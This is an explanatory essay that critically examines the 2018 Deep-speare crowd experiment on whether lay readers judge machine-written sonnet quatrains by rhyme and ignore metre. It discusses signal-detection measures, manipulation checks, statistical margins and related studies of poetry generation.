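# How lay readers judge machine-written verse: reliance on rhyme, neglect of metre, and what crowd tests measure

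## Rhyme, metre and the test of telling human verse from machine verse

For decades, researchers have been building programs that write verse. A common way to judge the quality of that verse is to show poems to ordinary readers and ask which ones a person wrote. When readers cannot tell, the researchers count the program as a success.

A reader can try to tell human verse from machine verse by checking only one feature of a poem. Rhyme is the obvious one to check because it is easy to see. Metre, the regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables in a line, takes more work. *Deep-speare* (Lau, Cohn and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that lay judges (readers without professional training in poetry) behave this way. Its crowd workers scored a sonnet generator the same with and without its metre component. How much that result proves depends on what rhyme and metre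 are, and on how the test works.

### Rhyme and metre in four lines

Two words rhyme when they share their last stressed vowel and every sound after it, as *day* and *May* do. A rhyme scheme gives lines that rhyme with each other the same letter. The opening quatrain, or group of four lines, of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 follows the scheme ABAB:

| Line | Rhyme |
|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | A |
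| Thou art more lovely and more temperate: | B |
| Rough winds do shake the darling buds of May, | A |
| And summer's lease hath all too short a date: | B |

Quatrains in sonnets can also rhyme AABB or ABBA, and a full Shakespearean sonnet rhymes ABAB CDCD EFEF GG over fourteen lines. Anyone can identify a quatrain's scheme from the last word of each line, without taking in the rest. Spelling helps even where pronunciation has changed. Few people today would pronounce *temperate* to rhyme with *date*, but the shared spelling still shows that the two words are paired.

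The usual metre of the English sonnet is iambic pentameter, in which each line has ten syllables, alternating unstressed and stressed. With the stresses in capitals, the second line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 reads "thou ART more LOVE-ly AND more TEM-per-ATE". The printed text doesn't mark these beats, so a reader has to say the line, aloud or silently, to find them. The reader also has to give *temperate* three syllables, where many speakers now use two, and count a light word like *and* as a beat.

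The mathematician Alan Turing used the same sonnet as an example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 essay on whether machines can think. He imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written the sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well in the first line. The machine answers that it "wouldn't scan", meaning that it would not fit the metre. Replacing *summer's* with *spring* removes a syllable and leaves two stresses side by side at the end of the line. The line still ends in *day*, which rhymes with *May*, so a reader who looked only at the line endings would notice nothing wrong.

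Metre is hard to check because good poets vary it. Hopkins and Kiela (2017), in *Automatically Generating Rhythmic Verse with Neural Networks*, accepted four variants of iambic pentameter that occur in Shakespeare's sonnets, including lines that open on a stressed syllable and lines with an extra unstressed syllable at the end. A dictionary is also not enough to locate the stresses, because they can depend on the surrounding words. They cite an estimate that the word *at* is stressed 40% of the time in general but 91% of the time before *the*. To test their own programs, they recorded fifty lines from each being read aloud and marked where the speaker put the stresses. A model with a metre component misplaced 23 stresses in its fifty lines, and the same model without the component misplaced 68.

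### The pair test and the single-poem test

In a pair test, the judge sees one human poem and one machine poem and tries to pick the human one. In a single-poem test, the judge sees one poem at a time and decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. Discrimination accuracy is the share of correct answers in either test.

Chance in a pair test is 50%, since every pair holds exactly one human poem. In a single-poem test, chance is 50% only when half the poems are human. In *Can Machine Generate Traditional Chinese Poetry?* (2016), for example, experts in classical Chinese verse judged a pool of 83 human and 180 machine poems, and correctly identified about 59% of the human poems and 69% of the machine ones. If every poem drew the same number of verdicts, they were right about 66% of the time, slightly less than the 68% they would have scored by answering "machine" for every poem.

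The practice of treating judges' low accuracy as a machine's success goes back to Turing. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. A machine then takes one player's place. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Builders of verse generators adopted this scoring but dropped the questioning, so their judges have only the poem and cannot ask its author, as Turing's interrogator could, why "a summer's day" should not be "a spring day".

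The pair format was in use for verse by 2016 at the latest. In *Chinese Poetry Generation with Planning based Neural Network*, Wang, He and colleagues (2016) took twenty poems by ancient Chinese poets, had their program write a new poem under each title, and showed the pairs to forty well-educated judges. The thirty-six without professional training in Chinese literature picked the human poem 50.1% of the time, while the four specialists did so 83.7% of the time. Judges could also answer that they could not tell. The untrained ones did so in 11.3% of cases and were right about 56% of the time in the rest, slightly better than guessing.

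Even in a plain pair test, a result close to chance is a different finding from a result at chance. *Controllable Generation from Pre-trained Language Models via Inverse Prompting* (2021) reports a pair test of Chinese poems in which 755 online users chose the human poem in 53.6% of 4,592 records. The paper suggests that the machine's poems may be close to human level for average users. That fairly describes the size of the gap, but random guessing on that many independent records would very rarely produce a figure as high as 53.6%, so some of those readers were probably picking up on a difference.

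English work on the question usually starts from Hopkins and Kiela, who ran a single-poem test. Lau and colleagues present their test as following it, although theirs used pairs. Hopkins and Kiela showed seventy people a random selection of short passages and asked them to class each as human or generated. There were nine machine passages and eight human ones. The participants, aged 17 to 80, were friends and members of poetry communities at the University of Cambridge. They were unpaid and took part as an intellectual challenge.

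Participants judged the human passages to be human 51.4% of the time and the machine passages to be human 53.8% of the time. The p-value for this difference was 0.718, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 72% of the time if they treated both kinds alike. Of the human passages, Shakespeare's was judged human least often, at 45%.

The choice of human poems probably helped the machine. Hopkins and Kiela took them from a website's "nonsense verse" category, in which sound matters more than sense, and matched them to the machine poems for ease of reading. This was a reasonable way to focus the comparison on form, but it also removed much of the advantage a human poet would have in making sense.

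### Why accuracy is not enough

In a single-poem test, a judge forms an impression of how human each poem seems and answers "human" when that impression is strong enough. The answers depend on how much human and machine poems differ, on average, in how human they seem to the judge, which psychologists call sensitivity. They also depend on response bias, the judge's general readiness to say "human" whatever the poem. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that the proportion of correct answers in such a test depends on both.

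The standard remedy is a measure called d-prime, written d′:

d′ = z(share of human poems called human) − z(share of machine poems called human)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, a larger share becomes positive, and a smaller one becomes negative. The result, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the judge's average impression of human poems and of machine poems. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell them apart.

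Suppose a judge calls 70% of human poems and 35% of machine poems human. The judge is then right about 70% of the human poems and 65% of the machine poems, so with equal numbers of each, accuracy is 67.5%. The z values for the 70% and 35% rates are 0.52 and −0.39, and d′, the difference between them, is about 0.91. If a more generous judge calls 90% of both the human and the machine poems human, accuracy is 50% and d′ is 0. The program's builder could truthfully announce that 90% of its poems had passed for human, but that figure would reflect only the judge's readiness to call any poem human.

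Accuracy leads to the right conclusion about the generous judge, but it can still mislead. Suppose the discerning judge becomes more lenient, and now calls 95% of human poems and 77% of machine poems human. The judge sees the difference as well as before, so d′ is still about 0.91, but accuracy has fallen from 67.5% to 59%. That fall would usually be read as a large improvement in the generator, even though its output hasn't changed. Two judges can also have the same accuracy but different values of d′. Georgeson's lecture notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, give a worked example in which doctors and a machine looking for tumours in X-rays are both right 80% of the time, but the doctors' d′ is 1.68 and the machine's is 2.36.

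Published results from single-poem tests look rather different when d′ is reported alongside them. Uthus, Voitovich and Mical (2021), in *Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse*, built on Hopkins and Kiela's method. They took a hundred quatrains by classic American poets, gave their program the first line of each, and had it write the other three. Three evaluators judged each quatrain. The accuracy and d′ figures below are calculated from the published shares, and accuracy assumes that half the poems were human.

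| Test | Human poems called human | Machine poems called human | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Kiela | 51.4% | 53.8% | 48.8% | −0.06 |
| Uthus and colleagues | 82.7% | 47.0% | 67.9% | 1.02 |
| *Can Machine Generate Traditional Chinese Poetry?* | 58.7% | 31.0% | 63.9% | 0.72 |

Uthus and colleagues stress that evaluators of Verse by Verse took almost half of the program's poems for human work. That share is not far below the 54% in Hopkins and Kiela's test, but the Cambridge readers in that test could not tell the human poems from the machine ones, while the Verse by Verse evaluators could do so fairly well and were simply inclined to say "human".

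A pair test removes the effect of a judge's general readiness to say "human", because the judge has to choose between two poems. A judge may still favour whichever poem comes first, so experimenters shuffle the order. Comparing two poems is also easier than judging one alone. By Georgeson's formulas, a judge with a d′ of 0.91 and no preference for either position would score about 74% in a pair test and roughly 67.5% in a single-poem test, so accuracies from the two formats can't be compared directly.

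Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the measure d′ is free of response bias only if the judge's impressions of both kinds of poem follow bell curves of equal width. Experimenters cannot check this from yes-or-no answers and need graded ratings of confidence.

### Cues and shortcuts

A d′ of 0 also does not show why the judge failed. The human and machine poems may have been alike in every way that matters, or they may have differed plainly in ways the judge did not consider.

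A cue is any feature of the text that a judge could use to decide. For example, a reader might look for spelling mistakes to tell genuine bank emails from fraudulent ones. Cue use is how strongly the mistakes sway the reader's decision, and cue validity is how well they separate fraudulent emails from genuine ones. Once fraudsters use a spellchecker, validity collapses, but the reader may go on relying on spelling just as much. This reader is taking a shortcut, which means deciding by one easy cue instead of by what matters, in this case whether the email really comes from the bank.

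Rhyme can stop being a valid cue in the same way. A literature professor rated quatrains for Lau and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each came from. For rhyme, human quatrains averaged 4.10 and those of a plain language model 1.57. A judge comparing the two would usually identify the human quatrain by picking the one that rhymed better. Quatrains from the full system, which had a component for rhyme, averaged 4.43, so the same method would be of little use against them and might even favour the machine.

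It is harder to measure which cues readers use, because this concerns the judges and not the poems. Hopkins and Kiela's nine machine poems show the difficulty. The *Supplementary material for paper "Automatically Generating Rhythmic Verse with Neural Networks"* (2017) prints all nine, with the share of readers who called each one human. That share averaged 52.5% for the four poems that rhyme in most or all of their lines and 47% for the three with no rhyme. But the two poems with a single rhyming pair did best, at 59.5%, and one quatrain in perfect AABB got only 45%. The nine also differ in theme, grammar and sense, any of which could explain the scores. To isolate one cue, an experimenter has to change that feature of a generator and leave the rest alone, as Lau and colleagues tried to do with metre.

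## The 2018 Deep-speare experiment with sonnet quatrains

Lau and colleagues could test metre on its own because their program, Deep-speare, handles wording, metre and rhyme in separate components. They could leave out the metre component, show people the new poems, and see whether accuracy changed. In this matched-model comparison, the two versions of the generator differ in only one feature. The team, four computer scientists and a scholar of English literature, presented the results in July 2018.

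### How Deep-speare writes a quatrain

The team trained the program on 2,685 sonnets, about 367,000 words, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They gave it no rhyming or pronouncing dictionary because they hoped to extend it to languages that lack one, and because they suspected that a modern dictionary would misjudge the rhymes of older poems.

The simplest version, LM, is a plain language model that gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, draws a word at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. A richer version, LM\*\*, also uses the spelling of each word and the lines already written. The extra information made it better at predicting sonnets it had not seen, with a perplexity of 80.4 against 90.1 for LM. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step.

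The rhyme model, RM, deals only with the words at the ends of lines. It turns the spelling of each word into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. In training, it worked on the assumption that each end word in a quatrain rhymes with exactly one of the other three. For the opening of Sonnet 18, it compared *day* with *temperate*, *May* and *date*, and adjusted itself to reduce this quantity:

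loss = max(0, δ − s₁ + s₂)

Here s₁ is the highest similarity score, s₂ is the second highest, and δ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when s₁ exceeds s₂ by at least δ. Training on many quatrains raises the similarity scores of pairs like *day* and *May* and lowers those of other pairs, without any labels showing which words rhyme.

To use the rhyme model, Deep-speare writes each line backwards, starting with the last word. It picks a rhyme scheme at random from AABB, ABAB and ABBA. It then chooses the line endings by a form of rejection sampling, drawing words until one meets a condition. A word that has to rhyme with an earlier ending must score at least 0.9, and one that should not rhyme must score 0.7 or less. If a thousand draws fail, the program starts again from scratch.

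The rhyme model agreed well with a pronouncing dictionary, with an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of reported rhymes that are real with the share of real rhymes that are found. A simple rule that compares the last vowel and the consonants after it scored 0.74. Most of the model's mistakes came from spelling. It gave *blood* and *stood* a similarity of 1.00, so Deep-speare would accept them as a rhyme, and it gave *sky* and *high* only 0.16. A reader who checks line endings by eye might also take *blood* and *stood* for a rhyme.

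The pentameter model, PM, handles metre by matching the letters of a line to ten alternating beats. Its loss is low when the line fits this pattern well. For each line, Deep-speare generates ten candidates and picks one at random, with the odds strongly favouring low losses. A candidate whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

Deep-speare therefore enforces rhyme much more strictly than metre. It rejects any word that fails the rhyme threshold, but it uses one of the ten candidate lines even if they all scan badly. The pentameter model was also the weaker component when the team tested it alone. It predicted the stress pattern of words correctly 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the baseline, an earlier program by Hopkins and Kiela. Some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the dictionary used to check its answers.

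The team trained all the components together, with some learned spelling information shared between them. The pentameter model performed very poorly when the components were trained separately. This matters for the version without metre, LM\*\*+RM, which Lau and colleagues describe only as the full model without the pentameter component. They do not specify whether they trained it from scratch or switched off the choice among ten lines in the finished system. If they switched it off, the language model would still reflect any effects of being trained alongside the pentameter model.

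### The crowd test

The judges were workers on CrowdFlower, a website that paid people small sums for short tasks. They took a pair test, with the two quatrains in random order. The team generated 50 quatrains with each of three versions: LM, LM\*\* and the full system, LM\*\*+PM+RM. They drew the human quatrains at random from the sonnets used for training.

Each task had five pairs and paid $0.05, or one cent per judgement. Four pairs were part of the experiment, and the fifth was a control meant to catch people who were clicking without reading. CrowdFlower automatically removed workers who got fewer than 70% of their controls right, and no worker could do more than three tasks.

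With at most three controls per worker, the 70% rule required workers to get every control right, since two out of three is only 67%. But it was a weak filter for anyone who did a single task, because a worker who guessed would pass one control half the time.

The control pairs were also easy to judge without attending to metre. Their machine quatrains came from a plain language model that had gone through the training sonnets once, whereas the models under test had up to thirty passes. *This AI Poet Mastered Rhythm, Rhyme, and Natural Language* (2020), a later article by the team in *IEEE Spectrum*, includes a line by a slightly trained version of Deep-speare: "came all me's beauty, except a nymph of song". Anyone who reads English can tell that something is wrong with this line without thinking about its rhythm. Passing the controls therefore showed that workers were reading the words,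 but not that they could hear metre or were trying to.

The magazine article also describes a failed first attempt that the conference paper leaves out. When the team first posted the task, workers identified the human poems almost perfectly. The researchers suspected that workers were pasting the poems into a search engine, and when they tried this themselves, the human poem always turned up. Control pairs don't reveal this kind of cheating, because a worker who searches for the text gets the controls right too. The team converted the poems to images so that nobody could copy the text, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%. Workers could still have typed a line into a search engine by hand, but at a cent per pair, few probably did.

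The paper, the magazine article and Lau and colleagues' conference slides all omit the number of workers and the number of judgements. The article also names a different platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a later study of Czech poetry, puts the number of crowd workers at 1,000, but none of the original team's three accounts includes this figure. This is a serious gap because the number of judgements determines how far chance could have moved the accuracies.

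### Results and the authors' conclusion

Accuracy fell as the system gained components, then stayed the same when the team removed the metre component. The d′ column below comes from applying the pair-test formula in Georgeson's notes to the published accuracies.

| Version | What it contains | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM | Plain language model | 74.2% | 0.92 |
| LM\*\* | Language model with spelling and earlier lines | 67.2% | 0.63 |
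| LM\*\*+PM+RM | Full system, with metre and rhyme components | 53.2% | 0.11 |
| LM\*\*+RM | Full system without the metre component | 53.2% | 0.11 |

Workers distinguished the plain model's quatrains from human ones (d′ = 0.92) about as well as the Verse by Verse evaluators did with the verse they judged (d′ = 1.02). When the quatrains came from the full system, workers did little better than chance.

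The first three results made Lau and colleagues suspect that the workers were judging by rhyme, so they tested LM\*\*+RM (the last row). They do not report how many quatrains they generated for this version or whether the same workers judged it.

The researchers took the identical score as confirmation that crowd workers "depend on only rhyme in their judgements", and concluded more broadly that "meter is largely ignored by lay persons in poetry evaluation". In their slides, they ask whether workers were using just rhyme and answer that the test with LM\*\*+RM "reveals that's the case".

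The first claim is about the people who took this test, and the second is about lay readers of poetry in general. Both depend on the metre component having made a noticeable difference, since even readers who cared only about metre would give equal scores to two sets of poems that scanned equally well.

The team's account for a general audience, *This AI Poet Mastered Rhythm, Rhyme, and Natural Language*, omits the version without metre and the conclusion about rhyme. It opens with the observation that the rhythm, rhyme scheme and basic grammar of Deep-speare's lines all seem fine at first glance, and that this is enough to fool many people.

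The same article describes a BBC radio presenter reading aloud a quatrain that news coverage of Deep-speare often quoted. It begins "With joyous gambols gay and still array, / no longer when he 'twas". She asked Adam Hammond, the literature scholar on the team, to interpret it, and he asked whether she had noticed the glaring grammatical error in "he 'twas", which expands to "he it was". She had not. The team attributed this to the Eliza effect, people's readiness to overlook a program's obvious faults and marvel at it, which is named after a 1960s chatbot. One presenter's slip is thin evidence about readers in general, but it suggests that lay judges may overlook grammar as well as metre.

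### The expert's ratings

Hammond, the literature professor whose blind ratings for rhyme appeared earlier, also rated metre, readability and emotion separately for the team. The ratings covered 120 quatrains, 30 from each of four sources. The table gives the averages out of 5, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Quality | Human | LM\*\*+PM+RM | LM\*\* | LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 3.87 ± 1.12 | 4.10 ± 0.91 | 4.07 ± 1.03 | 4.00 ± 0.73 |
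| Rhyme | 4.10 ± 1.35 | 4.43 ± 0.56 | 1.53 ± 0.88 | 1.57 ± 0.67 |
| Readability | 4.80 ± 0.48 | 2.70 ± 0.69 | 3.10 ± 1.04 | 2.77 ± 0.67 |
| Emotion | 4.37 ± 0.71 | 2.90 ± 0.79 | 2.93 ± 0.93 | 2.73 ± 0.51 |

The table omits LM\*\*+RM, the version on which the argument about metre depends, because Hammond did not rate it. Its poems therefore have no expert score for metre, though workers found them as hard to identify as the full system's.

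The metre scores of the other versions surprised the team. The plain language model, which had no metre component, scored 4.00, and the full system scored 4.10. Lau and colleagues concluded that a language model trained on sonnets picks up metre by itself. This is plausible because nearly every line in the training data follows the same pattern, so a model that learns which words tend to follow each other will also learn some of the rhythm.

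The full system also outscored the human poets, by 0.23 points on metre and 0.33 on rhyme. With thirty quatrains from each source and this much variation among them, chance alone could easily produce either gap. A rating for regularity would also count deliberate breaks in metre against a poem. In the University of Toronto's *Can a computer write a sonnet as well as Shakespeare?* (2018), Hammond explained that poets set up a metre to create expectations and then break it, often to signal a change in the speaker's emotional state.

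The gap in readability is much larger, with human quatrains averaging 4.80 and the full system's 2.70. Hammond therefore found the version that workers could barely tell from human verse much harder to read than human verse. It also scored slightly below LM and 0.40 below LM\*\*. The team took this as evidence that their focus on form had made the poems less readable. The comparison with LM\*\* partly supports this, but the difference from LM is negligible.

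All these scores come from one rater, Hammond, who was also an author of the paper. Hiding the source of each quatrain should have kept Hammond from favouring the team's best system, but the human poems were still easy to recognise. Hammond told the university that spotting the computer's work was "ridiculously easy", because it was often incoherent and ungrammatical. A rater who recognises a human poem may well score it more generously for emotion. The rhyming quatrains would have been just as easy to tell from those of LM and LM\*\*, which hardly rhymed.

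### What later researchers did with the result

In *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?*, Benhardt, Hase and colleagues (2018) quoted the claim about metre to argue that a thorough evaluation of poetry needs expert readers rather than lay judges. A panel of trained readers had judged their program's sonnets in a competition at Dartmouth College. A majority of the panel correctly identified every poem as human or machine, though the program won first prize among the machine entries.

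Benhardt and colleagues also criticised Deep-speare's rhymes. They printed two quatrains from the full system that, in their judgement, followed no acceptable rhyme scheme. The lines of one end in *man*, *men*, *sun* and *crown*. All four words end in the letter *n*, which suggests that the rhyme model had again matched spelling instead of sound. They thought a single bad rhyme could reveal that a machine wrote a poem, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the full system's quatrains had a visible flaw in the one feature that workers were supposedly checking.

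Another group, Jhamtani, Mehta and colleagues (2019), ran a similar test in *Learning Rhyming Constraints using Structured Adversaries*. They found an accuracy of 53.3% for Deep-speare quatrains that fitted one of the three rhyme schemes, which supports the original 53.2% for the full system. They did not test a version without the metre component, so their result adds no evidence on how the two versions compare.

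Xie and two members of the original team, Lau and Cohn, made a Chinese version of Deep-speare in *From Shakespeare to Li-Bai*. Building on the finding that a plain language model learns metre unaided, they kept only the language model and dropped the pentameter and rhyme components. In a single-poem test with ten human and ten machine quatrains, 171 native speakers correctly identified the source 45.15% of the time. The researchers had picked the ten machine poems as the best of the program's output. About four in five of these poems rhymed, compared with 17% of a sample of a thousand, so the program seemed to readers much better at rhyme than it was.

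A more basic objection to such tests is that a program could pass by copying. Chen, Gröner and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) that readers would naturally take a near-copy of a human poem for human work. They trained Deep-speare on a different collection of verse, generated a thousand quatrains, and found no quatrains or pairs of lines copied from the training material. Deep-speare's 2018 score is therefore unlikely to have come from copying real sonnets. The generated quatrains were, however, shorter than human ones and varied less in length.

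By 2024, Deep-speare was an old system that Chen and colleagues included for comparison with large language models. Results near or below 50% have since appeared for newer programs too. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers given no information about the poems' source identified it correctly 47.3% of the time, and they took the AI-written poems for human work more often than they did the human-written ones.

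## Does equal accuracy show that readers ignored metre?

When Lau and colleagues removed Deep-speare's metre component, workers' accuracy stayed at 53.2%. They concluded that workers were not using metre.

Equal ratings for batches cooked with and without saffron would show that diners ignore it only if five conditions hold. The saffron must have some flavour, because leaving out a stale pinch changes nothing. The two batches must be alike in every other way. The ratings must not be bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. A stronger flavour, such as chilli, must not mask the saffron. And enough people must taste each batch to distinguish a real difference from chance. Lau and colleagues' tables provide most of the evidence needed to check whether their comparison meets the same conditions.

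### Did the metre change?

Experimenters who alter a feature to see its effect often run a manipulation check, which is separate evidence that the feature changed. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, explains that checks matter most when a study finds no effect, because the process under study may be irrelevant to the outcome or the attempt to alter it may have failed. The meta-analysis treats checks as essential for ruling out a failed attempt, yet 51 of the 109 results it pooled came from studies that reported none.

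Lau and colleagues have no such check for LM\*\*+RM, which Hammond did not rate. The nearest evidence is Hammond's metre ratings of the other versions, where the full system scored only 0.03 points higher than LM\*\*. With thirty quatrains per version, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ±0.49 points, so the ratings are not evidence that the component improved the metre.

Lau and colleagues found that a plain language model picks up metre unaided, which weakens their conclusion about readers. If the language model was already writing good pentameter, removing the metre component may have left workers with no difference to notice. Benhardt and colleagues argued that Deep-speare could not produce sonnets if it were trained on prose such as *The Hunger Games*, because its rules on metre and rhyme are too soft. If so, much of its metre came from the sonnets it was trained on.

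Metre was also a poor cue for telling human poems from machine ones, since human quatrains scored slightly lower for metre than every machine version that Hammond rated. If the ratings follow bell curves, a worker who judged metre as Hammond did and always chose the more regular quatrain as the human one would be right about 45% of the time against LM\*\* and 44% against the full system. If LM\*\*+RM scanned about as well as LM\*\*, removing the metre component would have changed even this worker's score by only about one percentage point.

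A study of Korean verse shows why it is useful to check that a feature of the poems has changed before judging whether it matters to readers. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) instructed language models to make their poems more like human ones, then measured the changes. For length, line endings and variation in line length, the instructions closed between 72% and 107% of the gap between machine and human poems. An instruction to loosen the spacing between words closed only 13%. If readers had not responded to that instruction, a researcher without these measurements might have concluded that spacing does not matter to them, even though it had barely changed.

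### Did anything else change?

A manipulation check can also confirm that the experimenter changed only the intended feature, as *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* explains. This is hard to guarantee in Deep-speare, because the metre component chooses among ten whole lines and so affects anything that varies between them.

The most likely side effect is a change in readability. Hammond rated the full system 0.40 points less readable than LM\*\*. If choosing lines for their metre caused some of that loss, removing the metre component would have made the quatrains more readable and so harder to tell from human ones, while the worse metre would have made them easier to tell. The two effects could have cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 53.2% even among workers who noticed metre. This is only a possibility, because the margin of error on the 0.40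 is about 0.45 and the rhyme component could equally have caused the loss.

Removing the component could have had another side effect, which is to let through more lines with too many or too few syllables. The loss that the component uses to rank lines includes penalties for skipping vowels and for counting the same letters twice, so such lines should rank low when it is in place. Readers can see that a line is too long without hearing its stresses. This side effect would have raised accuracy, as bad metre would, so it cannot explain why the score stayed the same.

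Training the language model alongside the other components is a smaller concern, because it hardly changed how well the model predicted sonnets. The full system's perplexity was 80.2, against 80.4 for LM\*\*.

### Did accuracy have room to move?

An accuracy of 53.2% is only 3.2 points above chance. The quatrains were already so hard to identify without the metre component that the test could barely have registered an improvement, even if the component turned decent metre into excellent metre.

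Accuracy had far more room to rise than to fall. If removing the metre component had made the rhythm worse, and workers had cared, accuracy could have risen a long way, since it reached 74.2% for the plain language model's quatrains. The closeness to chance therefore weakens the argument less than the doubt about whether the metre changed.

Guessing would have shrunk any effect of metre on accuracy, since a worker who clicks at random scores 50% whatever the poems are like. Workers were 74.2% accurate on the plain model's quatrains, so up to 52% of those answers could have been guesses. With that much guessing, a ten-point effect of metre among attentive workers would have appeared as an effect of about five points.

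### The missing combination

To learn what two components do separately and together, an experimenter needs all four combinations of them. Lau and colleagues tested three.

| | No rhyme component | Rhyme component |
|---|---|---|
| **No metre component** | 67.2% (LM\*\*) | 53.2% (LM\*\*+RM) |
| **Metre component** | Not tested (LM\*\*+PM) | 53.2% (LM\*\*+PM+RM) |

Adding rhyme to LM\*\* lowered accuracy by 14 points, but adding metre to a version that already rhymed made no difference. No version with metre but no rhyme was tested, so these results don't show whether metre matters when the machine's lines do not rhyme.

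Equal accuracy might show that readers ignored metre, because a strong cue can hide a weak one. A worker who sees four neatly rhymed lines may decide at once that a person wrote them, but might pay attention to rhythm when the lines don't rhyme.

Workers could have kept choosing whichever quatrain rhymed better, without considering metre, even when both quatrains rhymed. Lau and colleagues could reply that this comparison gave workers the most reason to consider metre, because rhyme couldn't settle the question, but that assumes the two quatrains rhymed equally well. Hammond rated the full system's rhymes slightly higher on average than the human poets', and the ratings varied more than twice as much among the human quatrains, so workers who chose by rhyme would often have been wrong.

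Testing LM\*\*+PM would not have removed rhyme from the task either, because the human quatrain in each pair would still have rhymed. A cleaner test would use pairs in which neither poem rhymes, such as pairs in blank verse (unrhymed iambic pentameter).

### How many judgements would be enough?

Lau and colleagues do not report how many judgements the two identical percentages are based on, so they are weaker evidence of no difference than they seem. Such omissions are common. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 comparisons, based on human ratings, in papers from a 2019 conference on language processing. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34% of the experiments, and the number of workers for 28%.

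It is still possible to see how wide the margin of error would be for plausible numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for comparing two accuracies:

standard error of one accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% margin on the difference = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here p is the accuracy, n is the number of judgements, and SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors for the two versions. With p at 0.532 and 200 judgements per version, each standard error would be 0.035 and the margin would be 0.098, so the observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to 9.8 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 judgements per version, the margin would be 4.4 percentage points.

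These formulas assume that judgements are independent, but these judgements were not. Lau and colleagues generated only 50 quatrains for each of the main versions, so many workers probably judged the same ones. If one quatrain contains an obvious blunder, nearly everyone who sees it will get that pair right, and twenty such answers provide little more information than one. Miller found that allowing for such clusters made the standard error 1.9 and 3.1 times as large in two sets of questions for language models, but made little difference in a third.

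The last column of the table assumes 50 quatrains per version and a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgements of the same quatrain.

| Judgements per version | Margin if independent | Margin with correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 7.4 points |

With that correlation, the margin would never fall below 6.2 points, however many workers took part, because there would still be only 50 quatrains. If each worker judged several pairs, the answers would also be clustered by worker. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that simple margins like these can be too narrow when the data are clustered or when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

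The published accuracies are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which weakly suggests 500 judgements per version, or ten per quatrain, though many other totals would also fit. If that is right, metre could have had an effect of about six points, more than 40% of the effect of rhyme, and the two scores could still have been equal by chance.

Failing to find a difference therefore does not show that there is none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. If that threshold were five percentage points, two scores of 53.2% would pass the test with 1,000 independent judgements per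 version, but not with 500, or with 1,000 judgements that had a correlation of 0.1.

Park and colleagues applied this caution to their Korean poems. Five native speakers studying Korean literature ranked human poems only slightly above those that GPT-5.2 wrote under the new instructions. The p-value for the difference was 1.0, the maximum, but the researchers wrote that this "does not establish equivalence" and claimed only that the gap had narrowed.

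### Did workers use only rhyme?

The evidence that workers used rhyme is much stronger. The 14-point fall from LM\*\* to LM\*\*+RM is larger than any margin in the table, and Hammond's ratings confirm that the full system rhymed far better than LM\*\* did, a kind of check that the metre component lacks.

Jhamtani and colleagues found the same effect with a different method. Readers picked out the human poem 81.3% of the time when shown Deep-speare quatrains unfiltered for rhyme, but only 53.3% of the time when the quatrains fitted an accepted rhyme scheme. Only about one in 154 of Deep-speare's unfiltered quatrains fitted a scheme, so filtering changed the rhyming greatly. About one in four unfiltered quatrains from the team's own program already fitted, and filtering lowered accuracy by just four points, from 60.0% to 56.0%.

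Lau and colleagues went further and concluded that workers depended on *only* rhyme. But accuracy fell from 74.2% for LM to 67.2% for LM\*\*, although Hammond rated the two almost equally for rhyme (1.57 and 1.53). Something other than rhyme probably made the LM\*\* quatrains harder to identify. Workers may have been responding to better sense or grammar, since LM\*\* had access to the earlier lines of the quatrain and Hammond found its output slightly more readable.

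That seven-point fall might also be due to chance. Its margin of error would be 8.9 points with 200 independent judgements per version and 4.0 points with 1,000. If the test was large enough for the equal scores to be useful evidence about metre, then the fall was probably real, in which case workers were not using only rhyme. A test too small to establish the fall would also be too small to show that metre made no difference.

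The design may have encouraged workers to rely on rhyme. Two of the three original versions had no rhyme component, and neither did the model behind the control pairs. If tasks mixed the versions evenly, more than 70% of the machine quatrains that workers saw came from models that hardly rhymed, so workers who chose the quatrain with better rhymes would usually have been right. The controls also removed workers who could not tell human verse from the output of one of these models, which favoured people who noticed rhyme. Readers who read the poems outside this test might have weighed the cues differently.

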